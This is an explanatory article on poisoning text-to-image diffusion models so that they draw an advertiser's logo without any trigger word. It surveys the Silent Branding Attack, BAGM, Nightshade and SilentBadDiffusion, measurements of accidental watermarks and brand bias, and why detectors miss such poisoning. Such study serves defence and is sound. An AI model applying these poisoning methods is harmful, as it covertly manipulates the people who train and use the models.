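# Planting Logos in Image Generators Without a Trigger

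## How an image generator can learn a logo nobody asked for

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. Developers publish such models for anyone to download, and many people train them further on image collections that strangers have shared online. Suppose a user downloads a collection of attractive pictures, notices nothing odd in it and trains a model on it. The user then asks for "a photo of a backpack on a sunny hill". The result looks good and matches the request, except that the backpack carries the logo of a company the user has never heard of.

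*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full demonstration that somebody can plant a logo this way. In its scenario, a company owner wants exposure for a new brand, and an attacker adds the logo to part of a high-quality dataset before posting it on a data-sharing site. A model trained on this dataset draws the logo even though neither the user's prompt nor the dataset's captions mention it.

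### What the training rewards

An image generator learns from a large set of images, each paired with a caption. At every training step, the software picks a pair, adds a random amount of noise to the image, and has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy image and the caption. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the estimate closer to the noise that was added. This approach goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which reported that estimating the clean image instead gave worse pictures in early experiments.

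The quantity that training makes as small as possible is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \epsilon\,\big\|^2, \qquad z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

- $x$ is a training image and $y$ its caption.
- $z$ is a compressed version of $x$, which an encoder computes. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) made this compression popular because training on raw pixels often took hundreds of GPU days.
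- $\epsilon$ is the random noise, drawn from a normal distribution.
- $t$ is a time between 0 and $T$, drawn at random. The coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture $z_t$ contains at that time.
- $\tau(y)$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. Layers of the network that perform "cross-attention" connect these numbers to regions of the picture.
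- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with its weights $\theta$, and its output is the estimated noise.
- The double bars give the squared difference between true and estimated noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, noise draws and times.

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing some of the estimated noise at each pass. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption.

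Because $z_t$ is a known mixture of noise and a clean image, any estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the clean image, $\hat{z} = (z_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. The loss squares the errors, so the best possible estimate is an average over all the training images that could lie under this noise, weighted by how probable each one is given the caption. A logo appears in that average whenever the training data make it probable.

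### What happens to things the captions leave out

Let a share $p$ of the training images contain the logo, and let the captions be the same sort of captions whether the logo is there or not. Reading the caption then gives no information about the logo:

$$P(\text{logo} \mid y) = p \quad \text{for every caption } y$$

A network that fitted such data perfectly would put the logo in a share $p$ of its pictures, whatever the prompt. If the captions of all the training images with the logo, and no others, had included "with an Acme logo", the network would always add the logo when a prompt contained that phrase and never otherwise. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, and some scenes have no surface where a logo could sit, so this reasoning indicates the direction of the effect but gives a poor estimate of its size.

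People who personalise image models ran into the effect long before anyone used it on purpose. They typically train on a few photographs of a subject, such as their own dog, with a short caption that names only the dog. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) shows a model trained this way drawing the dog on a couch when the prompt asks for a lake. Captions that also described the surroundings fixed this. *ACCORD* (2025) describes a red backpack that always appears beside a girl in the training photographs; the resulting model tends to add a girl nobody requested. Detailed captions also reduced this kind of overfitting in *Stencil* (2025).

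Kim, Park and Rhee (2024) examine the captions most carefully, in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*. They trained on the same pictures with four styles of caption. When the caption named only the subject, other objects from the photographs kept appearing in the output. Naming those objects reduced this, and describing them in detail often reduced it further. The fourth style also described the subject in detail, which weakened the link between the subject's features and the word meant to stand for it. So the model ties what a caption describes to the words that describe it, and ties the remaining features to something else.

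Personalisation captions all contain the same made-up identifier, and Kim and colleagues found from the network's attention maps that the model had tied the unwanted objects to this identifier. An uncaptioned element therefore stays independent of any word only if the captions have no word in common that the model could tie it to. A large, mixed dataset comes close to meeting that condition, but a dataset for learning one artistic style may not. When Jang and colleagues tested models trained on tarot cards, their prompts included a fixed style phrase, and some of the logo's appearances may depend on that phrase. This makes little difference to the victim, since anyone who wants the style has to type the phrase.

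Jang and colleagues tested the free-floating case. They trained a model on images of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never described it, and then gave the model plain prompts, such as one for a cozy campfire scene. The toy appeared in all the results they show. This was the easiest version of the test because every training image contained the toy.

The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the captions. Practitioners often use software to write them, and *VIVECaption* (2026) notes that automatic captioning models often miss small details such as text within an image. They would likely miss a small emblem on a sleeve too. A cautious user who replaces a dataset's captions with newly generated ones is therefore no safer unless the new captions name the emblem.

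One might still expect the prompt to push the logo out during generation, because most systems exaggerate the prompt's influence. They use classifier-free guidance, which computes the noise estimate twice, once with the prompt and once with empty text ($\varnothing$), and stretches the difference by a factor $\omega \geq 1$:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

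If training has made the logo equally likely with and without text, it cancels inside the brackets but remains in the first term. A logo that depends on a word stays inside the brackets, where $\omega$ magnifies it. This reading of the formula suggests that guidance does little to suppress a logo that isn't tied to a word and strengthens one that is, though no experiment here confirms it.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and poisoned data

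Most people who train an image model start with a finished one and continue its training on a smaller set of images, which is called fine-tuning. The loss stays the same and only the data change, so a few thousand pictures, or even a few dozen, can shift what the model draws. The same pictures would have had little effect in the far larger set that the original developer used.

The usual way to make fine-tuning cheap is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$, of size $n \times m$, and learns only a correction:

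$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = AB$$

Here $A$ has size $n \times r$ and $B$ has size $r \times m$, with $r$ far smaller than $n$ or $m$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 10$, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million. On the language model GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. The corrections fit in a small file that people can share separately from the model. People can also add several corrections together, such as one for a subject and one for a style. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing stock of ready-made LoRA files on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. If a logo recurred in the images used to train a LoRA, the correction can encode that logo too.

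An attacker can also cause this deliberately, through data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning in its glossary as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. To plant a logo, the attacker replaces the pair $(x, y)$ with $(x', y)$, where $x'$ is the image with the logo blended in and the caption $y$ is unchanged. The poisoning ratio, $p$ in the calculation above, is the share of training images that the attacker has altered.

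### Secret word, ordinary word, no word

Some attacks on image generators produce the planted effect only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern that the attacker has chosen and ordinary users would not type. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the meaningless word "tq" at the start of the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues note that such a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would disrupt the model's ordinary behavior and arouse suspicion. This makes secret triggers poorly suited to advertising, since hardly anyone would see the logo.

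A concept-tied attack takes effect when the prompt names an ordinary thing. Jang and colleagues tested one by adding the logo only to images with "backpack" in their captions. If 50 images in a set of 1,000 show a backpack, an attacker can put the logo on every backpack in the fine-tuning data with a poisoning ratio of just 5%.

A trigger-free attack affects prompts in general, without requiring a particular word, as with the toy in the campfire scene. The backpack on the sunny hill is another example, provided that requests for a skateboarder or a kitchen carry the same risk. A trigger-free attack is still data poisoning, but it does not meet the glossary's definition of a "backdoor" poisoning attack, which requires inputs that follow a particular pattern.

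Wang and colleagues put the difference between secret triggers and trigger-free attacks into one formula. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $i$ any prompt, $\eta$ an operation on the prompt such as adding "tq", and $\mathcal{O}_S$ the set of images that show the planted effect. The strength of the planting is

$$\alpha = P\big(\mathcal{M}(\eta(i)) \in \mathcal{O}_S\big)$$

With a trigger, $\eta$ changes the prompt. Without one, $\eta$ leaves the prompt alone, a case they call "unconditional".

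Their purpose was defensive. They wanted artists to be able to prove that somebody had trained on their pictures, so they applied a barely visible warp to the images and looked for the same warp in a model's output. Because they ran both versions at several poisoning ratios, their results also show what doing without a trigger costs. The figures are the share of generated images in which a classifier found the warp:

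| Share of training images altered | No trigger | Trigger word in captions and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

The trigger-free column stays fairly close to the simple prediction that the effect appears in a share $p$ of the output, mostly a little below it. The low values call for caution because Wang and colleagues evaluated each model on 50 images by default, so 12% is six images, and models not trained on the altered data scored 5.1% on average across their fine-tuning tests. Warping a whole picture also differs from putting a logo on an object. Still, the gap between the columns is very large, and the default settings gave the trigger-free version the stronger warp.

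One advantage of omitting the trigger was that the method still works when the person training the model writes new captions for the images. A trigger word works only if that person keeps the original captions.

### Attacker, victim and viewer

In data poisoning, the attacker can only alter images and share them. The attacker doesn't control which model the victim trains, how long training lasts, or whether the victim adds clean images from elsewhere. Based on the figures above, adding clean images would considerably weaken a trigger-free attack but hardly affect one that uses a trigger word.

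The victim is the person who trains on the data. They have every altered image and full control over the training, so they are best placed to find the logo if they think to look. The victim is usually also the first to view the generated pictures. Later viewers who find one on a website have no dataset to inspect and may not know that a model made it.

An attacker can instead edit the model's weights, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. This attacker can shape the training itself and test the result before releasing it, but the victim has to accept a model from the attacker. Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, within a few fine-tuning steps. Although the title refers to data poisoning, their method also adds a term to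 the loss to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and only whoever runs the training can do that.

Jang and colleagues consider that increasingly impractical, because people now download open models and fine-tune them on their own machines. The argument is sound for base models downloaded directly from a known developer, but weaker for LoRA files, which users routinely download from strangers and which consist entirely of weights those strangers set.

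## 2022 to 2025: logos and watermarks that appear with no attacker

Image generators produced marks that nobody had requested well before anyone planted one on purpose. The earliest well-documented cases involve watermarks, the semi-transparent names that stock-photo agencies print across previews to discourage unpaid use. Researchers later counted how often unattacked models put famous logos on ordinary products. Anyone who suspects an attack needs these counts, because a logo is suspicious only if it appears more often than it would without an attack.

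### Stock-photo watermarks in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, and that same month users were generating pictures with a distorted stock-photo watermark across them. Getty Images, the agency behind the "Getty Images" and "iStock" marks, sued Stability AI, which had funded and helped develop the model. The High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), collects test results, user reports and internal messages that show which versions produced the marks and roughly how often.

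The technical experts on both sides agreed that the model reproduced the visible mark because its training data included images with it. They thought the mark had probably been on many different pictures with different captions in the training data, since repeating a single watermarked picture would have made the model memorise all of it. This fits the reasoning about captions in the previous section.

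The experts also agreed that the prompt makes a large difference. Versions 1.2 to 1.4 produced iStock marks for prompts containing "vector art", a style of digital illustration, and a notice to Stability in September 2022 warned that this happened "very frequently". Getty's mark appeared for "news photo", probably because Getty's websites carry so many news photos. These accidental marks were partly tied to concepts in the prompt. But a user of version 2.1 got the mark after asking for a photo of two girls hugging, and another reported something like it on half of their pictures of a Japanese temple garden.

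| Version or stage | Evidence of watermarks |
|---|---|
| Version 1, before release (July 2022) | A Stability employee estimated one in every 20 to 25 architectural renders |
| Versions 1.2 to 1.4 | iStock marks for "vector art", Getty marks for "news photo" |
| Version 2.1 | Getty marks for "news photo" and in users' pictures from ordinary prompts |
| Stable Diffusion XL, early test model (March 2023) | An employee reported a watermark in every other picture |
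| Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and version 1.6, as released | None in 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce one; four pictures in separate tests |

None of this shows how often watermarks appear in everyday use. Stability tried to estimate the rate using 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of real users' prompts. It made 4,000 requests to each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL 1.0 and 1.6, and no watermarks appeared. If the sample were representative, a rate above about three prompts in a thousand would be unlikely. The experts thought that this test probably underestimated the rate, partly because the collection leans towards artists, and that Getty's tests overestimated it because they relied heavily on Getty's own captions. The judge declined to estimate the rate.

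The internal messages allow a rough check of the prediction that an uncaptioned mark appears in the output about as often as in the training data. In February 2023 an employee wrote that a model in training still drew clearly visible watermarks, as expected when half of the data had them. A month later a colleague reported watermarks in every other picture from the early XL model. The figures match, but they come from informal remarks that may not refer to the same training run.

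From version 1.2, Stability filtered out images that its software rated as more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but the marks kept appearing. It cleaned the data again before releasing XL, and the High Court of Justice found that ordinary users of the released XL and version 1.6 no longer had the problem. So removing a mark from the training data works if the filter is good enough and the developer knows what to look for. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*, in December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings, and the appeal she allowed Getty concerns copyright.

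Video generators also produced watermarks. ModelScope text2video, from a lab of the Chinese company Alibaba, became widely available in March 2023. Know Your Meme's *ModelScope text2video* records that many of the model's clips had a visible Shutterstock watermark. OSAI Index's *ModelScopeT2V* lists WebVid, a collection of about ten million Shutterstock preview clips, among the training data. Willison (2022) had already made that collection searchable, in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*. There is no count of how many generated clips had the mark. In *how to remove that watermark!?*, a discussion on the model's download page, one user reported removing it by fine-tuning the model on other material.

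### Famous logos on ordinary products

Developers treated watermarks as defects and filtered them out. They have less reason to filter out an Apple logo on a laptop, since many real laptops have one. If captions call such a picture "a laptop" without naming the brand, the model learns to associate the logo with the word "laptop". The result is brand bias, the tendency of an unattacked model to draw well-known brands for prompts that name none.

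Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, measured the frequency of logos while testing ConceptLens, their tool for finding tampered or biased training data. They wrote prompts for 30 everyday objects, nearly all in the form "a girl holding a laptop", and ran them on nine models. Each prompt had three versions: the plain one, one with the words "with brand" and one with "without brand". They generated 160 pictures per version from each of five open models and 20 from each of four closed ones, about 79,000 in all, and checked them by hand. The table gives the share of pictures with a clearly recognisable logo for three of the objects.

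| Model | Cola | Cola, "without brand" | Laptop | Laptop, "without brand" | Potato chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9% | 4% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% | 21% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 59% | 0% |
| Flux-1 | 59% | 49% | 24% | 59% | 0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3 | 20% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
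| Midjourney | 35% | 30% | 85% | 55% | 0% |
| TongYiWangXiang | 70% | 85% | 20% | 35% | 10% |

Seven of the nine models drew at least some Apple logos on laptops, but the rates varied widely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew one in 1 of 160 pictures, and Midjourney in 17 of 20. Logos were rare on many other products, and the five open models never drew a recognisable one on an energy drink, a wallet or a portion of fries. The highest rate for any prompt without an added phrase was 96%, for Flux-1 and a luxury bag, but that prompt asked for a bag "with monogram", which is close to asking for a logo.

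DALL-E 3 drew no Apple logos even when the prompt included "with brand". Chang and colleagues suspect that its maker, OpenAI, checks finished pictures with brand-recognition software before showing them to the user. Any such check missed some logos, because the model still put them on cola cans and bags of chips.

They conclude that adding "without brand" doesn't significantly reduce logos and may even increase them. Their own figures show that the phrase sometimes helps, though users can't rely on it. For laptops it raised the logo rate in five models and lowered it in two, while for cola it lowered the rate in five and raised it in two. Stable Diffusion 3.5's rate for cola fell from 74% to zero, but "with brand" also cut it to 3%, so the model was very unlikely to be following the instruction. Perhaps the word "brand" makes branded goods more likely whether "with" or "without" precedes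 it, and any change to the wording also changes the whole scene. Some of the differences for the closed models amount to three pictures out of 20.

For nearly all the products that attracted logos, one brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded pictures, often well above its market share. Chang and colleagues attribute this to imbalance in large web datasets and found no sign of commercial favouritism. For example, Alibaba's image generator, TongYiWangXiang, tended to depict electric cars as Teslas, even though Alibaba was an early investor in the carmaker Xiaopeng.

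### Prompts chosen to evoke a brand

Two other projects measured brand bias with prompts designed to bring it out. Their figures are useful for comparing models and remedies, but they overstate how much bias an ordinary user would see.

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CIDER*, wrote 220 prompts, of which 100 aim at one kind of brand each and 120 combine several. A typical one asks for a tourist photographing a fairy-tale castle with a digital camera, which tends to produce a Canon camera and a Disney castle. They tested Imagen 4, Seedream 3.0, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, and left out DALL-E because its filters often removed branded content. To grade a picture $I$, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, lists the brands in it and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The Brand Neutrality Score is then

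$$\mathrm{BNS}(I) = \exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} s_i\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.75,\ \gamma = 0.9$$

where $s_1$ is the highest of the $n$ confidence values, $s_2$ the next and so on. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, each further brand adds a little less to the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score falls. A picture without brands scores 100%. One brand that the grader is certain of brings the score down to 47%, two to 24% and three to 13%.

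With the plain prompts, the four models averaged between 29.7% and 32.4%. If all the pictures were alike, each would have between one and two confidently identified brands. Adding words such as "no logo" raised the averages to between 33.7% and 38.8%, and FLUX.1's average rose the least.

CIDER works by rewriting the prompt. Software first checks a generated picture for logos and for resemblance to known brand styles. If it finds any, the vision-language model breaks the branded element down into features and suggests alternatives of the same general kind. A formula ranks these by how far they are from the branded feature and how close they stay to the subject of the prompt. The software adds the highest-ranked alternatives to the prompt and generates the picture again. This raised the averages to between 43.9% and 51.8% and slightly lowered the automatic ratings of picture quality. A score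 of 47% still corresponds to one brand detected with certainty, so the method reduced brand bias but did not come close to eliminating it.

The score also penalises a castle that merely looks like Disney's, so it is a poor measure of logos alone. Shen and colleagues used the same vision-language model to suggest the alternatives and to grade the results, which could inflate their method's scores. They report that human evaluators also preferred their method.

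Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, built a larger test of 1,759 prompts around 12 brands. For each brand, about 50 prompts name it, as in "BMW car", and up to 100 only hint at it, as in "German car". A vision-language model classifies each generated picture as one of the 12 brands or "no brand". The brand presence score is the share of pictures classified as the intended brand.

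The average score rose from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.62 for XL and 0.75 for 3.5, while the two versions of FLUX.1 scored 0.73 and 0.74. These averages combine prompts that name the brand with prompts that don't, so 0.75 is not the rate at which logos appear unrequested. Malarz and colleagues had also removed prompts whose test pictures didn't show the brand, which raises every score. The grader also reported a brand in 21% of pictures that had none. When the researchers erased the BMW badge from 99 pictures, the grader still labelled every car a BMW, so the score reflects a product's shape as well as its logo.

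The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5, Puma's score rose from 0.36 to 1.00 and Apple's from 0.34 to 0.70, while Audi's and Emirates' barely changed. Several of the brands with the largest gains are known mainly by a small emblem, which suggests that newer models draw such details more cleanly. Chang and colleagues found a similar rise in logos on cola, apart from a dip at version 2.1.

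Watermarks became rarer over successive versions of Stable Diffusion, while brand logos became more common. Developers were removing watermarked images from the training data while the models were getting better at reproducing what remained. A logo that the filters miss today will probably look sharper than it would have in 2022. All three surveys date from 2025, so their rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for 2026 generators.

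### What an unexpected logo is evidence of

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a downloaded dataset and then finds a logo in a picture. How far this should raise their suspicion depends on how much likelier the logo is with an attack than without one:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{logo})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{logo})} = \frac{P(\text{logo} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{logo} \mid \text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}$$

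The last fraction is the odds of an attack before anyone saw the picture. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, an unattacked Stable Diffusion 3.5 put a recognisable logo in 74% of cola pictures. Even if an attacked model did so every time, the first fraction on the right would be 1/0.74, about 1.4, so a single picture would hardly change the odds. For a company too small to feature in the original training data, the denominator, which is the clean model's rate, is close to zero. If we invent rates and suppose that a clean model drew the company's logo once in 10,000 pictures and an attacked one once in five, the fraction would be 2,000. It stays large with other rates as long as a clean model almost never draws the logo.

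An attack could promote a famous company's logo, and brand bias would make it harder to notice. Running the same prompts on the model as it was before fine-tuning would show whether the logo had become more common. Apple logos on 40% of laptops would be normal for Midjourney but a huge increase for Stable Diffusion 2.1. A familiar logo in an odd place, such as on a tree or a loaf of bread, would also be stronger evidence of an attack than one on a product that normally has it.

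Image generators sometimes make up emblems and garbled lettering, so an unknown logo in one picture is weak evidence that the logo was in the training data. If the same logo appears in pictures from unrelated prompts, it almost certainly comes from the training data, but it may have got there without an attacker. Stable Diffusion learned to reproduce Getty's watermark though nobody involved wanted it to, and a model trained on a small dataset from one shop's website could also learn the shop's logo by accident. Finding out whether a logo was planted requires examining the training pictures, ideally next to the originals, because an attacker will have added the logo to photographs that didn't have it.

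## 2023 to 2025: tying a brand to a word

Image generators that nobody has attacked already put famous logos on some products, and from 2023 researchers showed how an attacker could deliberately strengthen the link between a product and a brand. Their attacks tied a brand to a concept, and the first ones altered the generator. Later ones altered only the training images, as the Silent Branding Attack does, but unlike that attack they still depended on words in the prompt.

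### BAGM: three places to hide a brand

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, imagined a fast-food company paying a technology company for exposure in its image generator. Whenever a prompt contained "burger", the picture would be likely to include the company's branding, blended in subtly enough to avoid a backlash. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) had already planted a hidden backdoor in an image generator by altering its text encoder. *BAGM* applied the idea to marketing by tying everyday words to brands, so that "burger" brought up McDonald's, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola.

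An image generator processes a prompt in stages, and they attacked three of them separately.

- The tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces and looks up a number for each. The "surface" attack adds a rule at this point: if the number for "burger" turns up, the software inserts the brand's numbers beside it or in its place. The model's weights stay the same, but the model receives a different prompt from the one the user typed.
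- The text encoder turns the numbers into the signal that guides the picture. The "shallow" attack fine-tunes it on branded photographs whose captions use only the everyday word.
- The image network estimates the noise. The "deep" attack fine-tunes this network on the same photographs and leaves the text encoder alone.

The photographs came from a web crawl of about 3,000 stock images. Vice and colleagues removed those with no logo, competing brands or the wrong object. This left 1,376, from which they used 250 for each product. They then generated about 21,000 pictures from captions containing one of the three words, taken from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A classifier labelled each picture as the ordinary product, the brand or neither. The table gives the share labelled as the brand.

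| Model | No attack | Tokenizer | Text encoder | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 14% | 47% | 88% | 76% |
| Kandinsky | about 17% | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | about 22% | 88% | 71% | 67% |

The rates without an attack come from dividing each attack's rate by the increase that Vice and colleagues report for it. Their 2.3-fold increase for the tokenizer attack on Stable Diffusion is inconsistent with the others for that model and looks like a misprint for 3.3. In their summary, they report more than five times the usual bias, but only two of the nine attacks reached that level.

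The classifier also overstates how often the pictures advertise the brand. A separate captioning program named the brand in 8% to 39% of the same pictures, depending on the attack. Some of the pictures probably resembled a McDonald's burger without showing a readable logo.

More fundamentally, the tokenizer attack only works for brands the model can already draw, because it just inserts a request for the brand without the user's knowledge. Vice and colleagues took its success on DeepFloyd-IF as a sign that the original training data contained these brands. The attack wouldn't work for a new company's logo, though the other two attacks could in principle teach the model one.

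In a follow-up, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Vice, Akhtar and colleagues built models with the same three brands to test their measures of bias. One set responded to the trigger words. Another set, which they called "extreme", could show the brands even without those words in the prompt, but produced a narrower range of pictures. A user who asked for something unrelated and received a branded drink would soon notice that the model was faulty.

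All of these attacks, like the poisoned LoRA files that came later, require the attacker to control the software or the weights.

### From altered weights to altered data

In *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the attacker no longer has access to the training itself and can only add captioned images to the training data. The paper proposes the method partly as a defence for artists and other image owners, who could use it to make unauthorised scraping costly.

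Nightshade is designed to make a model draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. It takes real dog photographs with correct captions and changes them too slightly for people to notice, so that the numerical features an image model computes from them resemble those of a cat. The model then learns to connect "dog" with cat features. Putting dog captions on cat pictures has the same effect, but anyone who compares the pictures with the captions will see the mismatch. That method also needed 500 to 1,000 images to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, while Nightshade needed about 100.

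*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also alters only data. Its method, SilentBadDiffusion, makes a model reproduce a specific copyrighted picture, in a scenario where the copyright owner wants evidence for a lawsuit. Software breaks the picture into elements, gives each a descriptive phrase and generates a new, harmless-looking image around each element. None of these images closely resembles the original, but a prompt that combines all the phrases leads the model to reassemble the elements. The method worked with a poisoning ratio of 0.20%. More advanced versions of Stable Diffusion needed fewer training steps because they are better at combining things they learned separately.

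Advertising appears again in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* by Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024). In one of their examples, the model puts a Nike T-shirt on the person whenever a prompt contains both "boy" and "eating". They made pictures with the planted feature, left it out of the captions and kept only pairs that passed a standard automatic check that picture and caption matched. They also included clean pictures for each word on its own, so the model would learn to respond only to the combination.

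The paper's main measurements concern other features, such as a bald president in a red tie, which the attack linked to the words "president" and "writing". With varied prompts containing both words, Stable Diffusion XL drew this in 65% of pictures after the attack, up from 12% before. With only one of the words, the rate rose from 4% to 10%. Prompts with only one word, which the attack was not meant to affect, changed much more when it linked female professors to "professor" and "cinematic". Their rate rose from 15% to 49%, while the rate with both words rose from 9% to 69%.

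*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) includes an even more direct advertisement, which ties "electric car" to the Tesla logo.

### Why one target picture can't carry a logo

Neither Nightshade nor SilentBadDiffusion would serve an advertiser well. SilentBadDiffusion reproduces a whole picture, and only for a prompt that lists its parts. Jang and colleagues similarly object that Nightshade teaches the model a fixed target image. In their example, the target is a picture of a cat, and a prompt for a dog playing in a pool produces that picture instead of a cat in a pool. When they used many different cats as targets, the model either kept drawing dogs, because the original images outweighed the changes, or produced much worse pictures.

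This description is a little unfair to Nightshade. Shan and colleagues match each altered photograph with its own generated cat and report similar results with more complex prompts. However, they generate all the cats from the same plain prompt, "a photo of a cat", because consistent targets reinforce one another. Their automatic test also checks only whether the classifier still detects a dog, so a missing pool wouldn't affect the score.

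For the model to learn a logo alone, the logo has to be the only thing that recurs across the altered images, while the objects, lighting, angles and styles around it change. If every altered image pushed the model towards one photograph of a branded backpack on a beach, the backpack, the beach and the logo would always occur together, and nothing in the training would teach the model to separate them. A model that has learned the logo alone can add it to a picture that otherwise follows the user's prompt.

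Pasting a flat copy of the logo onto varied photographs meets part of this condition. Jang and colleagues found that models trained on such images drew the logo prominently, much like a watermark. The models probably reproduced the flat, detached look because it recurred in the training images along with the logo.

### Pepsi for "cola"

Real photographs of branded products avoid that problem, since the logo already follows the curve of a can and is lit the same way. Chang and colleagues used such photographs in a small experiment inspired by prompt-specific attacks like Nightshade. They wanted prompts that contained "cola" but not "Pepsi" to produce images of Pepsi.

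The researchers downloaded 125 images with clear Pepsi branding and no other cola brand. They used software to caption them, then changed every "pepsi cola" in the captions to "cola". They duplicated the images to make 500 and added these to 100,000 ordinary captioned pictures, so the altered pairs made up about 0.5% of the data. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mixture.

After one or two epochs, which are full passes through the training data, the model still drew unbranded cola. After the third, most pictures had something resembling the Pepsi logo. Clearly recognisable logos took longer:

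| Epoch | Pictures with a recognisable Pepsi logo |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 29.0% |
| 10 | 54.8% |

The model picked up the general look of the brand before it could draw the emblem properly. Anyone who checked an early version for readable logos would have found almost none.

Chang and colleagues say that the test prompts contained "cola" but don't give their wording or the number of pictures per epoch. They report no comparison model fine-tuned on the 100,000 ordinary pictures alone. Their survey of unattacked models is a rough substitute, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew no recognisable cola logos there. An increase from roughly zero to more than half is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether Pepsi also began to appear in pictures of other drinks or of unrelated things.

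Their detection tool, ConceptLens, could not filter out the Pepsi images before training. It had done much better against Nightshade, whose designers meant its images to escape automated checks. In a test based on 500 captioned pictures of dogs, ConceptLens caught every Nightshade sample, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. A simpler comparison of image and caption caught 89%, with a false positive rate of 19%.

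These checks detect conflicts between a picture and its caption. Nightshade creates such a conflict because the altered dog has the features of a cat. A photograph of a Pepsi can captioned "a can of cola" does not, because the caption is true, though less specific than it could be. Chang and colleagues concluded that the shift in meaning was too weak for their tool to detect.

The same fact makes intent hard to prove. The researchers hadn't edited any photographs, and a drinks company that published many attractive pictures of its cans with the caption "cola" would produce the same kind of data.

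### Concept sparsity

Five hundred images can matter among 100,000 because of what Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity, which means that only a tiny part of even an enormous training set concerns any one thing. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images that developers often use for training. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049%, or 0.104% when they included words of similar meaning.

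Let $c$ be the share of training images that concern the concept, and $p$ the poisoning ratio. If the attacker puts every altered image into that concept, the share of the concept's images with the logo is

$$q = \frac{p}{c}$$

A small $p$ can therefore produce a large $q$. The number of ordinary cola pictures in the Pepsi experiment is unknown, but if cola had been as common as "dragon" is in LAION-Aesthetic, there would have been about 50. The 500 Pepsi images would then have made up roughly 90% of all the cola pictures in the fine-tuning data.

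Training on clean images before fine-tuning gives a model surprisingly little protection. Shan and colleagues tested the crude attack with mismatched captions on three trained models that had seen an average of 986,000 clean images per concept. When they continued training on 100,000 new images, adding 750 mislabelled ones corrupted the target concept about 85% of the time. For most concepts, the mislabelled images would have far outnumbered the relevant clean images in the new data.

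Clean images did matter when they were part of the same training run. In models that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade images needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, averaging 2% of that number.

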